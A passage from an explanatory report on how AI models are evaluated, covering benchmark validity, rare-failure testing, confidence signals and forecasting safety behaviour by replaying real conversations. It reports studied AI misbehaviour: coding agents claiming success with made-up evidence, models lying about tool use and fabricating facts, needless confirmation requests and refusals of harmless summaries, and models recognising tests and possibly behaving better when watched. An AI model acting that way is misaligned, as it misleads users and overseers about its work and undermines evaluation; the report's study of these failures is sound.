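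Epoch has begun to review benchmarks itself. In the round of eight reviews that Mantell and Stewart describe, it graded one benchmark as verified and three as flawed, and couldn't reach a verdict on the other four because information was missing. These reviews show that an outsider often can't find out whether a benchmark is sound, though the eight benchmarks weren't a random sample.

Benchmark scores also depend on the model's settings. OpenAI raised GPT-5.6's score on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles, by changing two API settings. One kept the model's earlier reasoning, and the other let the software condense the context as it grew. A company that uses the same model without these settings will probably get a different result.

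### Predicting success from a task's demands

An average benchmark score is a poor predictor of performance on a particular task because it doesn't show what made the questions difficult. Zhou and colleagues tried to measure this in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They defined 18 scales that cover several kinds of reasoning and knowledge a question demands, how unusual the question is, and other sources of difficulty. A language model rated about 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale, most of which run from 0 to 5.

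Next, they compared these ratings with the results of 15 language models. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, much like a 50% time horizon. A model might reach level 4 in scientific knowledge but only level 2 in spatial reasoning. A separate predictor, trained on the ratings and results, estimated whether a model would answer a new question correctly.

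Microsoft Research, whose staff took part in the study, reports that these predictions were right about 88% of the time for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. That figure is hard to judge without knowing how often the models were right. If a model was right 88% of the time, always predicting success would be just as accurate.

Zhou and colleagues' comparison with other predictors is more informative. They trained some of these on numerical summaries of each question's text, and fine-tuned a language model to make predictions from the text itself. The predictor that used demand ratings had its clearest advantage on tasks and benchmarks absent from its training data, although every method was less accurate on these than on familiar ones. This would be expected if the ratings capture something general about difficulty. A predictor that relies on wording can learn that a model does well on one benchmark's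 style of question, but this helps little on other benchmarks.

The ratings also exposed problems with construct validity. A benchmark based on civil-service examinations was meant to test logical reasoning, but its questions also required specialist knowledge, so a model could reason well and still score badly. TimeQA, which tests reasoning about time, had mostly medium-difficulty questions, so it couldn't distinguish well between two very strong models or two very weak ones.

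These results concern transfer from one benchmark to another. Benchmark questions are usually short and have definite answers, while someone who asks for a research report may not be able to list everything that would make it good. To apply the method at work, a company would have to rate its own tasks and then check the predictions against a sample of finished work. Even before that check, the ratings might show that a job has demands none of the benchmarks covered.

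### Large and small differences

Despite these problems, benchmark scores contain a lot of information. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, including those in different subjects. In *Observational Scaling Laws*, a 2024 study of dozens of publicly available models, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found that a single underlying factor accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in scores on a set of standard benchmarks. A common factor would be unlikely if each score reflected only the quirks of one test.

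Newer and more capable models also do more real work. The Remote Labor Index consists of freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each model's work with a paid professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which the model's work is at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives results for three models. For comparison, Vellum's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 Benchmarks Explained* gives the same models' scores on the hardest part of the original FrontierCode.

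| | FrontierCode, hardest part | Freelance projects automated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 29.3% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 13.4% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.7% | 6.3% |

The coding benchmark ranks the models in the same order as the freelance projects do, even though most of the projects involve no programming. With only three models, this would happen by chance one time in six. The benchmark is a worse guide to the size of the differences between models. Opus 4.8 scored more than twice as high as GPT-5.5 on the benchmark but automated only about a third more projects.

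When the Remote Labor Index first appeared, the best agent automated 2.5% of projects. The best rate has since risen to 15.8%. That increase is too large to dismiss, although the newer models also had better scaffolds, which may account for some of it. Even at the higher rate, a model could lead every benchmark in its field and still fail to satisfy the client on about five projects out of six.

A strong correlation across all models is compatible with the failure of Epoch's index to separate two leading ones. Let r be the correlation between benchmark scores and performance at work among models of every level of ability. Now consider a group whose benchmark scores are less spread out, with a standard deviation u times as large as in the full set. If the relationship is a straight line with the same amount of scatter everywhere, the correlation within the group is

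r' = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

A benchmark that starts with a correlation of 0.9 quickly becomes less useful as the models get closer together. The last column gives the chance that the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen models is also better at the work, assuming that scores follow a bell curve.

| Spread of scores, compared with all models | Correlation | Higher scorer is better at the work |
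|---|---|---|
| Same | 0.90 | 86% |
| Half | 0.72 | 76% |
| One-fifth | 0.38 | 62% |
| One-tenth | 0.20 | 56% |

Most buyers choose among a few leading models, so their choice usually falls near the bottom of this table. A public benchmark can help them rule out models that are far behind, particularly if it resembles their work and developers haven't trained on it. To choose among the remaining models, buyers need to compare them on their own tasks, marked to their own standard.

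Such a trial has to be fairly large to detect modest differences. Suppose one model succeeds at 70% of a company's tasks and another at 80%. If the models attempt separate sets of tasks, each needs about 290 for the company to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Giving both models the same tasks can reduce that number, and so can grading partial success, as Epoch did. If the work is expensive and takes days to grade, a company may never test enough tasks to tell two good models apart.

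## Error analysis: which inputs fail, and what gives a wrong answer away

A company that tests a good model on a few hundred of its own tasks may see only a handful of failures. These could be random slips, or they could all come from one type of request that will keep failing. Testers can look for that type of request before release, but to catch a random slip, an operator needs a warning sign in the answer itself.

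### Failures that cluster on a few inputs

In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied failures in school arithmetic that small models almost always get right. They turned nine word problems into templates with blanks for names, objects and numbers, then filled in the blanks to make about 100,000 versions of each. In one version, a juggler has 168 balls, half of them are golf balls, and 2/7 of the golf balls are blue. They ran three models many times on each version and counted a failure only if the model's most common answer was wrong.

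In the cases they feature, a single value accounted for most of a model's failures on a template:

| Model | Value in the problem | Share of versions | Share of failures | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | One part water in a sugar-to-water ratio | 7% | 86% | Needlessly converts cups into teaspoons |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2/7 of the balls are blue | 3% | 82% | Works out 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24 |
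| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 35 plots of fruit | 11% | 81% | Multiplies 35 by 43 incorrectly |

Other failures were more spread out. On a template about popcorn, for example, no value stood out nearly as much for Gemini.

Even a strong pattern like this doesn't identify which questions the model will get wrong. gpt-oss-20b failed on about 0.03% of all versions of the juggling problem. If 82% of those failures involved 2/7, which appears in one version out of 31, the model failed on roughly 1% of the versions with 2/7, so predicting a failure whenever 2/7 appears would be wrong about 99% of the time. But the failure rate with 2/7 is more than 100 times the rate with other fractions, so a tester can find failures faster by focusing on versions with 2/7.

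### What voting removes

Majority voting means taking the most common of several answers. It usually picks the right answer when a model's errors are random, because no single wrong answer comes up as often, but it picks a wrong one when a systematic failure makes the model keep repeating the same mistake.

The table shows the chance that a vote gives the right answer when there are only two possible answers and the attempts are independent.

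| Right on one try | Right after 5 votes | Right after 25 votes |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.1% | over 99.999% |
| 60% | 68% | 85% |
| 40% | 32% | 15% |
| 10% | 0.9% | practically never |

Voting makes results worse on any question the model usually gets wrong. The hypothetical System B has a 90% chance of getting each task right, while System A always fails on the same 10% of tasks. Five votes would raise System B's accuracy to 99.1% but leave System A's at 90%.

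Voting works better when there are many possible wrong answers, because they split the vote. In one problem, Qwen had to work out what percentage of a dolphin's length some smaller fish covered, which was exactly 25%. Kim and colleagues print seven answers. Three are 25% and the other four are all different (24.75%, 24.7%, 24.73% and 24.72%), so the right answer would win the vote with less than half of the answers.

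A tester can also use voting to estimate how many failures are systematic. On the sugar-and-water template, increasing the number of votes from 4 to 16 cut Qwen's failure rate from 0.30% to 0.02%, so most of those failures were random. On the fruit template, the rate fell only from 0.44% to 0.31%.

The concentration figures also depend on voting. When more answers went into each vote, the remaining failures clustered more on a few values, because voting had removed the random failures. A product that answers each question only once will fail more often than these figures indicate, and on a wider range of inputs.

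### Measuring very rare failures

Rare failures take an enormous number of ordinary trials to measure. If a model's failure rate is p, the standard error of an estimate from n trials is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

Estimating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that requires about 10^−5 / (10^−6)², or ten million, trials. That many trials would contain about 100 failures, give or take 10. On a test of 1,000 questions, a model with this failure rate has a 99% chance of a perfect score, and a model that fails ten times as often has a 90% chance.

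Kim and colleagues reduce the number of trials with the cross-entropy method, which learns where failures are common and tests more heavily there. It works as follows:

1. Fill in the template at random, with every value equally likely, and run the model on the results.
2. Take the versions that failed and work out how often each value appears in them, correcting for any values that earlier rounds tested more heavily.
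3. Shift the sampling slightly toward the values that appear most often. The new frequencies get a weight of 10%, and the previous probabilities keep 90%.
4. Repeat for ten rounds, so that risky values come up more and more often.
5. Mix in some ordinary random sampling, between 10% and 50%, so that the test still covers the rest of the template.
6. Draw the final sample and reduce the weight of each failure to make up for the extra testing.

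If P(z) is the chance of drawing version z in an ordinary random sample and Q(z) is its chance under the learned sampling, the estimated failure rate is

(1/N) × Σ f(z) × P(z) / Q(z)

where N is the number of trials, the sum runs over all of them, and f(z) is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success.

For example, suppose that all of a model's failures come from 1% of inputs, and that it fails on 1% of those. Its overall failure rate is 1 in 10,000, so 10,000 ordinary trials would contain one failure on average. If half the trials used the risky inputs, there would be about 50 failures. Each would have a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, and the estimate would be 50 × 0.02 / 10,000, which is again 1 in 10,000. An ordinary sample would need about 500,000 trials to contain 50 failures.

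The largest saving was 156-fold, for Gemini on the fruit template with 16 votes per question. With four votes, the method saved almost nothing on the same template, because random errors hid the pattern. No other combination of model and template saved more than about 17-fold, and a few saved nothing. Each trial is a full round of voting, so a trial with 16 votes requires 16 answers from the model.

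These measurements can distinguish models that look identical on an ordinary benchmark. On the dolphin template with 16 votes, all three models were more than 99.9% accurate, but Qwen failed 2.4 times as often as gpt-oss-20b (0.061% compared with 0.025%), and Gemini's failure rate was 0.033%. The ranking was different on a template about rolling dice, where Gemini failed on 0.3% of versions, gpt-oss-20b on 2.6% and Qwen on 7.2%. So a very low failure rate on one kind of problem is weak evidence about another, even within school arithmetic.

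The method needs a task with known right answers that a tester can vary automatically. It also needs failures to learn from, but gpt-oss-20b and Gemini each had none on several templates. Kim and colleagues haven't tried it on larger models, whose failures may be too rare to find this way or may follow other patterns.

### Consistent errors and random ones

Other researchers have found that errors become more random as models reason for longer. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split a model's error into two parts:

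error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average behaviour is from the right answer, and variance is how much its answers differ from one attempt to the next. If success counts as 1, failure counts as 0 and the model succeeds on a task with probability p, then

1 − p = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p)

The left side is the failure rate, and the terms on the right are bias² and variance. Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as variance divided by total error, both summed over all tasks. System A has no variance, so its incoherence is 0. System B has a variance of 0.09 and a total error of 0.10, so its incoherence is 0.9.

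A model can be reliable overall and still have high incoherence. If a model's success rate on every task rose from 50% to 90%, its variance would fall from 0.25 to 0.09, but its incoherence would rise from 0.5 to 0.9.

Hägele and colleagues took at least 30 answers per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several Qwen3 models. Their tasks included graduate-level science questions and software problems. Incoherence was higher on questions that drew longer reasoning. Difficulty explains part of this, since models reason for longer on harder questions. But when the researchers split the answers to each question into a longer and a shorter half, the longer half was more incoherent, although the two halves were about equally accurate. In larger Qwen3 models, errors were more consistent on easy questions and more random on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy.

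These results are compatible with those of Kim and colleagues, who studied easy arithmetic and used voting to remove most of the variance before looking for patterns. Hägele and colleagues studied single attempts, often at hard questions. When they averaged several of o4-mini's answers, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers and bias stayed the same. Voting leaves systematic failures behind for the same reason. Both studies suggest that a strong model's remaining failures on easy tasks will tend to be systematic. Kelly and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-6.2 Astra, whose few failures on Humanity's First Exam, a set of questions most people find easy, were nearly always on the same questions.

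Operators should expect more random failures on long tasks, where voting is often impractical because an agent can't, for example, send an email five times and keep the best version.

### How agents go wrong

In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) read the records of 1,184 failed runs by coding agents and sorted them by cause. The agents worked through a command line and used seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, in three scaffolds. For each run, the researchers identified the decisive error, the one that eventually made the run fail.

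| Cause of the decisive error | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Acted on an unchecked assumption | 30.7% |
| Lacked necessary knowledge | 24.0% |
| Ignored or forgot a stated requirement | 14.9% |
| Had a reasonable plan but carried it out badly | 8.8% |
| Met an obstacle outside its control | 8.8% |
| Misread output, ignored contrary evidence, acted too soon or other | 12.8% |

In more than half the runs, the agent already had the information it needed to avoid the mistake. For example, one agent tried to move into a project's folder, saw no error message and assumed it had succeeded. It then built a website in the wrong place. The mistake happened at step 2, but no error appeared until step 23.

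Categories like these are useful only if different people would assign them in the same way. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

which is 0 if coders agree no more often than chance and 1 if they always agree. Two coders who agree on 90% of runs, when chance alone would produce 60%, have a kappa of 0.75. Zhao and colleagues report values between 0.78 and 0.94 for their main labels. However, Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels before two people reviewed each run, so the reviewers may have agreed partly because they started from the same draft. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) compared two separate panels of annotators on 182 failed agent runs and found a lower kappa of 0.66.

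The failed runs lasted a median of 27 steps, but the median decisive error came at step 7. Agents also made mistakes in successful runs, and in 71% of those runs they recovered from at least one. The bigger difference was in how agents reacted to error signals. Before recovery became impossible, agents responded to at least one signal in 92% of successful runs, compared with 37% of failed runs. In 26% of failed runs, the agent reported success with made-up evidence, so an agent's own report is a poor guide to whether it succeeded.

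Zhao and colleagues identified these errors with hindsight. To test whether the errors could be caught in time, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the beginnings of 600 runs and judge whether each was already beyond recovery. Its warnings were right 82% of the time, but it caught only 18% of the unrecoverable runs when given just the task's name, and 29% when given the task's requirements. It flagged fewer than one failure in ten before recovery became impossible.

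### Warning signs in a single answer

There are four common ways to estimate whether a particular answer is right:

- **Stated confidence.** The model says how sure it is, for example on a scale from 0 to 100.
- **Token probabilities.** Software averages the (log) probabilities that the model gave to the tokens it wrote.
- **Agreement between samples.** The model answers the same question several times, and software checks whether the answers mean the same thing.
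- **Probes.** Researchers train a small classifier to predict from the model's internal activity whether its answer is right.

The best-known measure of agreement is semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2024. As *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) explains, software puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, so "Canberra" and "It is Canberra" count as one answer. The entropy is then

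H = −Σ p_c × ln(p_c)

where p_c is the share of answers in group c. If ten answers divide into seven for Canberra, two for Sydney and one for Melbourne, H is 0.80. If all ten agree, H is 0, and if all ten differ, it is 2.3.

Stated confidence is the easiest signal to get from a commercial model. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) measured how well it separates right answers from wrong ones for 33 models on multiple-choice questions. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest at 0.81, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.77, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.65.

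The scores behind these averages differ by subject. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.89 on applied and professional questions but 0.49 on natural science. The averages also depend on how a tester asks. Twenty of the models had also taken a test in which they could keep or withdraw each answer, and their discrimination on that test didn't predict their discrimination on this one at all.

Even recent models are often confident when they are wrong. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six companies, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5. In one part of the test, 120 of 167 wrong answers came with a stated confidence above 80, and only 15 with a confidence below 50.

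In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) found that a small change in how models are asked for their confidence can change the confidence they state. The researchers asked five small Qwen2.5 models for a number from 0 to 100, and separately for one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea". The correlation between the two was only 0.13. When the models could answer or pass, with a penalty for wrong answers, they passed on 27% of the questions where they had stated a confidence of 90 or more.

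Ghosh and colleagues also compared the signals' Brier scores (lower is better) on 842 questions, of which the models got 28% right. Always predicting a 28% chance of success would score 0.202. After adjustment on separate questions, stated confidence scored 0.171, a probe scored 0.152 and agreement between ten samples scored 0.147. Agreement was the best predictor despite having the worst calibration. Stated confidence looked well calibrated mainly because, after the adjustment, it stayed near the average success rate, so it did little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

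Probes need access to a model's internal activity, which companies usually don't provide for commercial models. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) tested a probe on Gemma 2, a small open model with 2 billion parameters. The probe's discrimination was 0.88, compared with 0.80 for token probabilities and close to 0.5 for stated confidence. The model was right about 81% of the time. At the standard threshold, the probe would have let through about 65% of the answers and sent the rest to a person. Of the answers let through, 95% were right.

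Nearly all of those questions asked the model to find an answer in a passage of text. On the few that tested common misconceptions, the probe's discrimination fell to 0.62. Alves and Vermeersch found that the probe transferred only modestly to new datasets. Token probabilities had a discrimination of 0.80 when averaged over the answer alone, but 0.64 when averaged over everything the model wrote.

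### An on-device model that is always confident

*Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, an August 2026 audit by Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, tested the model that Apple lets developers build into their apps. The model has about 3 billion parameters and runs on the user's device, and typically no one checks its answers.

The model's stated confidence hardly ever moved from the top of the scale. On factual questions it averaged 98.8 out of 100, and its discrimination was 0.47. Of the model's factual answers, 68% were both confident and wrong. Three other small models the researchers tested also had discrimination close to 0.5.

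The model also confidently answered 69% of questions with a false premise, such as ones about something that doesn't exist. Yet it refused to summarise 18% of a set of harmless texts.

Users couldn't have spotted the errors from the way the answers were written. Pandey and colleagues trained a classifier on 15 visible features, including length, readability and hedging words, and its discrimination was only 0.55.

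Agreement between samples worked much better. The researchers had the model answer each question five times and abstain if the answers disagreed too much. On 103 factual questions, the results work out as follows:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 44 | 59 | 0 |
| Five answers, with abstention | 24 | 5 | 74 |

The system's accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 43% to 83%, but it answered only 28% of the questions and withheld 20 answers that would have been right. The share of false-premise questions it answered confidently fell from 75% to 3%. Part of that improvement probably comes from general caution, since it also abstained on most ordinary factual questions.

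This might be worthwhile for an app that can pass difficult questions to a larger model or a person. But it takes five times as much computation, which drains a phone's battery, so Pandey and colleagues suggest using it only when the stakes are high.

### When every sample is wrong

A method that looks only at agreement between a model's answers can't detect a systematic failure. If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, its semantic entropy is 0, the same as if it had given the right answer ten times.

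In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters. They sampled 15 extra answers to each question and separated the errors that every sample repeated from those that varied. They then tested how well each signal distinguished the errors from right answers. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B on science questions.

| Signal | Errors that varied | Errors repeated every time |
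|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Probes on this model and a second one | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Among signals that need no training, semantic entropy was the best at detecting errors that vary from one answer to the next, but it did slightly worse than guessing on repeated errors. Repeated errors never vary by definition, while right answers sometimes do, so the errors look slightly more trustworthy than right answers. Probes did better on repeated errors because a model's internal activity can differ between right and wrong answers even when both are completely consistent.

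Errors that varied became much less common in larger Qwen and Llama models, but repeated errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. If newer models follow the same pattern, checking for agreement will detect a shrinking share of their errors.

A second model can help detect errors if it doesn't make the same mistakes. Qwen2.5-14B repeated the same error every time on some questions, and the larger Llama 3.1 70B consistently made that error on only 9.6% of them. This is why adding a probe on a second model improved detection.

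Less encouragingly, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that models choose the same wrong answers to multiple-choice questions more often than chance would predict. In one collection of 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. In another, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

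The two studies measured different things. Tan and colleagues took questions that one model got wrong and found that the other usually didn't repeat the error. Kim, Garg and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong, and multiple-choice questions often include a tempting wrong answer. Suppose an operator accepts an answer whenever two models agree, and both models are wrong on 5% of four-choice questions. The operator would accept wrong answers on 3% of all questions if the models agreed 60% of the time when both were wrong, and on 1.7% if they picked wrong answers at random.

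Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Errors in the answer key may explain part of the agreement between accurate models, because when the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer are counted as agreeing on a wrong one. Shared errors also distort evaluations in which one model marks another: the marking model overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too.

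An operator who wants to use a second model as a check should therefore test both models on questions from the actual job that have known answers, and measure how often they give the same wrong answer. The check will miss those errors.

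## Forecasting behaviour by replaying real conversations

Before a developer replaces one model with another, it can have the new model answer messages that users sent to the old one. The share of bad replies is a forecast of how often the new model will misbehave after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested this method, called deployment simulation, on OpenAI's models in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, and compared the forecasts with the rates they measured later. The method predicted most of the large changes between models. But over all the behaviours they tracked, it did no better than assuming that a new model would misbehave as often as the last one.

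### How a replay works

The procedure is as follows:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model.
2. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and delete the rest.
3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and add any that turn up to the list of categories.
5. Fix the instructions for the grader, a language model that labels each reply, and record the share of replies in each category as the forecast.
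6. After release, run the same grader on the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

The study covered the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. It tracked 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a tool. All were rare, with GPT-5.4's measured rates ranging from 2 to 322 per 100,000 replies.

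The researchers compared the forecasts with two alternatives. The previous-rate baseline assumes that each behaviour will be exactly as common as it was with the last model. The other baseline uses OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real requests that had made earlier models misbehave, which cover nine of the disallowed-content categories. Models fail on these far more often than in ordinary use, so the researchers converted the test results into forecasts with a separate formula for each category:

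log(q) = α × log(x) + β

Here x is the failure rate on the difficult prompts and q is the rate in production traffic. They had only three earlier models for estimating α and β, so these forecasts were unreliable. For example, when GPT-5.4 passed every difficult prompt about non-violent crime, the formula predicted 0.7 violations per 100,000 replies. The actual rate was 11.4, and the simulation had predicted 12.0.

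Williams and colleagues registered their hypotheses and first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. GPT-5.4 was already in use by then, but nobody on the team had looked at the outcomes. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

### Up or down?

A developer may mainly want to know whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Both methods made a forecast in 13 cases where the actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%), and the difficult prompts in 7 (54%). Across all 20 categories, the simulation got the direction right in 84% of the cases with a change that large.

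Three of the difficult prompts' six wrong predictions were about extremism. No model had failed any of the extremism prompts, so they predicted no change each time, which counted as wrong. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 cases out of 10 and the difficult prompts in 7. In the 14 cases where rates changed by less than a factor of 1.5, the simulation was right 8 times and the difficult prompts 9 times. A developer also can't know before release which behaviours will change by a factor of 1.5 or more.

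The forecasts also had a correlation of 0.91 with the actual rates, measured on a log scale over 60 pairs (20 categories for each of three releases). A high correlation is easier to get here because some behaviours are always a hundred times as common as others. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the previous-rate baseline. The median error is about a factor of 1.5 for both.

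### Assuming that nothing changes

To compare the methods formally, Williams and colleagues used a score that penalises a forecast for making the outcome look unlikely. If the grader flags K of N replies and the forecast rate was p, the loss is

−[K × ln(p) + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] / N

and lower is better. A forecast of exactly zero would make the loss infinite if the behaviour ever occurred, so they turned counts into forecasts with the formula (K + ½) / (N + 1).

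The simulation beat the previous-rate baseline on 11 of the 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher. The one-sided p-value was 0.66, meaning that if the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the simulation would occur 66% of the time. These are some of the best and worst forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
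|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method's clearest success was its forecast for lying about tools. The rate of this behaviour tripled, and the simulation predicted the new rate to within 5%. The worst failure was calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The rate of this behaviour also tripled, but the simulation underestimated it by a factor of 21. Calculator hacking alone accounts for nearly 90% of the amount by which the simulation did worse overall than the previous-rate baseline.

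The simulation did better than the previous-rate baseline on 8 of the 11 behaviours that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but on only 3 of the other 9. Some of this pattern is inevitable, since the baseline forecasts no change and is hard to beat when little changes. Still, the pattern suggests that the simulation detects real differences between models but adds errors where the models don't differ.

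The evidence that replay forecasts better than the difficult prompts is also weaker than it first appears. Replay had the lower loss on six of nine categories, with a p-value of 0.047, but the researchers don't treat this result as confirmatory because they found and corrected a mistake in the baseline after seeing the outcomes. The forecasts from 6 March, the only ones made before GPT-5.4's release, gave p-values of 0.64 against the previous rates and 0.13 against the difficult prompts.

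### Finding new kinds of misbehaviour

A test for a particular behaviour can't reveal one that nobody has thought of. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1. When the researchers later ran their automated search on a simulation of that release, they found the behaviour, so running the search before release would have alerted OpenAI to it.

The researchers had also predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misaligned behaviour in more than about 1 in 35,000 replies, and a search of its real conversations found none. In a sample of 700,000 replies, a behaviour that occurs at that rate would appear about 20 times on average, and at least 10 times with a probability of 99.5%. The result therefore supports the prediction only if the search would detect any behaviour that appears ten times. The only evidence that it would is that it found calculator hacking, a relatively common behaviour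 in GPT-5.1.

### Unlike environments and unlike conversations

A replay can go wrong in two ways. The simulated environment may differ from the real product, for instance because a search tool returns something else, or users may send the new model different messages from the ones they sent the old one. To separate these errors, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after release. The forecast error is then the product of two ratios:

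forecast / actual = (replay on GPT-5.2's conversations / replay on GPT-5.4's conversations) × (replay on GPT-5.4's conversations / actual)

The first ratio measures the effect of using old conversations, and the second measures the effect of the environment. Errors in opposite directions can partly cancel. For example, if old conversations made a rate 1.5 times too high and the environment halved it, the forecast would be 75% of the actual rate.

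Most of the largest errors came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the real product, a problem they say they have since fixed. Using old conversations had only a small effect, but this may not hold for later models. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are similar products, and a model with a major new ability could attract quite different requests.

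Old conversations can also give misleading forecasts because a model's behaviour changes while it is in use. In the median category, rates varied more from week to week within one release than between releases. OpenAI sometimes changed its standing instructions during a release, which may explain part of the variation. The finding still suggests replaying the most recent conversations available, whereas the study used conversations from a long period.

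The environment's errors help explain why the previous-rate baseline was so hard to beat. The baseline comes from the real product, so it contains no simulation error, but it ignores every change in the model. A forecaster could combine the two methods by replaying the old conversations with both models and multiplying the old model's actual rate by the ratio of the new simulated rate to the old one. For hate, the simulated rate rose from 14.3 for GPT-5.2 to 25.1 for GPT-5.4. Multiplying GPT-5.2's actual rate of 17.9 by 25.1 / 14.3 gives a forecast of 31.4 for GPT-5.4, whose actual rate was 39.0.

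For the nine categories where the paper gives all the necessary figures, the adjusted forecasts have a median error of a factor of 1.2, compared with 1.5 for the simulation alone and 1.4 for the previous rates. This is a small calculation made after the fact, but the adjustment would be easy to register in advance for another release.

### Tests that models recognise

Another advantage of replayed conversations is that, unlike most tests, they don't look like tests. A model shows evaluation awareness when it detects that it is being tested. If it then behaves better, it will seem safer than it is, and adding more questions of the same kind won't reduce the error.

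Williams and colleagues gave transcripts of GPT-5.2's work to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from real use or a test. The copy labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from every group of ordinary tests as tests, including programming tasks, mathematics problems and tests for scheming. It also labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests. The figure for replayed conversations was 5.1%, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

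The detector relied mostly on cues in the format, such as an exam-style question or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it mislabelled came from users who were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

A transcript can look like a test even if the model never considered that while working, so the researchers also searched the model's written reasoning. In 1.2% to 26.8% of alignment test runs, GPT-5.2 mentioned that it was probably being tested, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. It reasoned about how someone would grade or monitor it in 62% to 76% of those tests, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. The rates in replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones. These measures don't show how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, although a monitoring model judged that it affected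 decisions more often in the alignment tests than in the replays.

A good test result can be almost impossible to interpret when the model is aware of being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, describes an evaluation by Apollo Research in which Astra mentioned being tested in 41% of runs at a high reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence for or against its alignment.

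The same report shows that models sometimes suspect they are being tested during replays too. When OpenAI replayed coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed this evaluation awareness in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. A commenter on the forum version of OpenAI's announcement, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, names tool errors and unexpectedly changed files as triggers, though both also happen in real use.

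### Imitating an agent's tools

Coding agents are much harder to replay than chat. One task can involve hundreds of tool calls that read and change files, and the files will have changed since the original conversation. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could also cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model imitate the tools. They tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff and gave the imitator four aids:

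- the original conversation, so that it could return the same result for the same tool call
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands
- a database of past tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services

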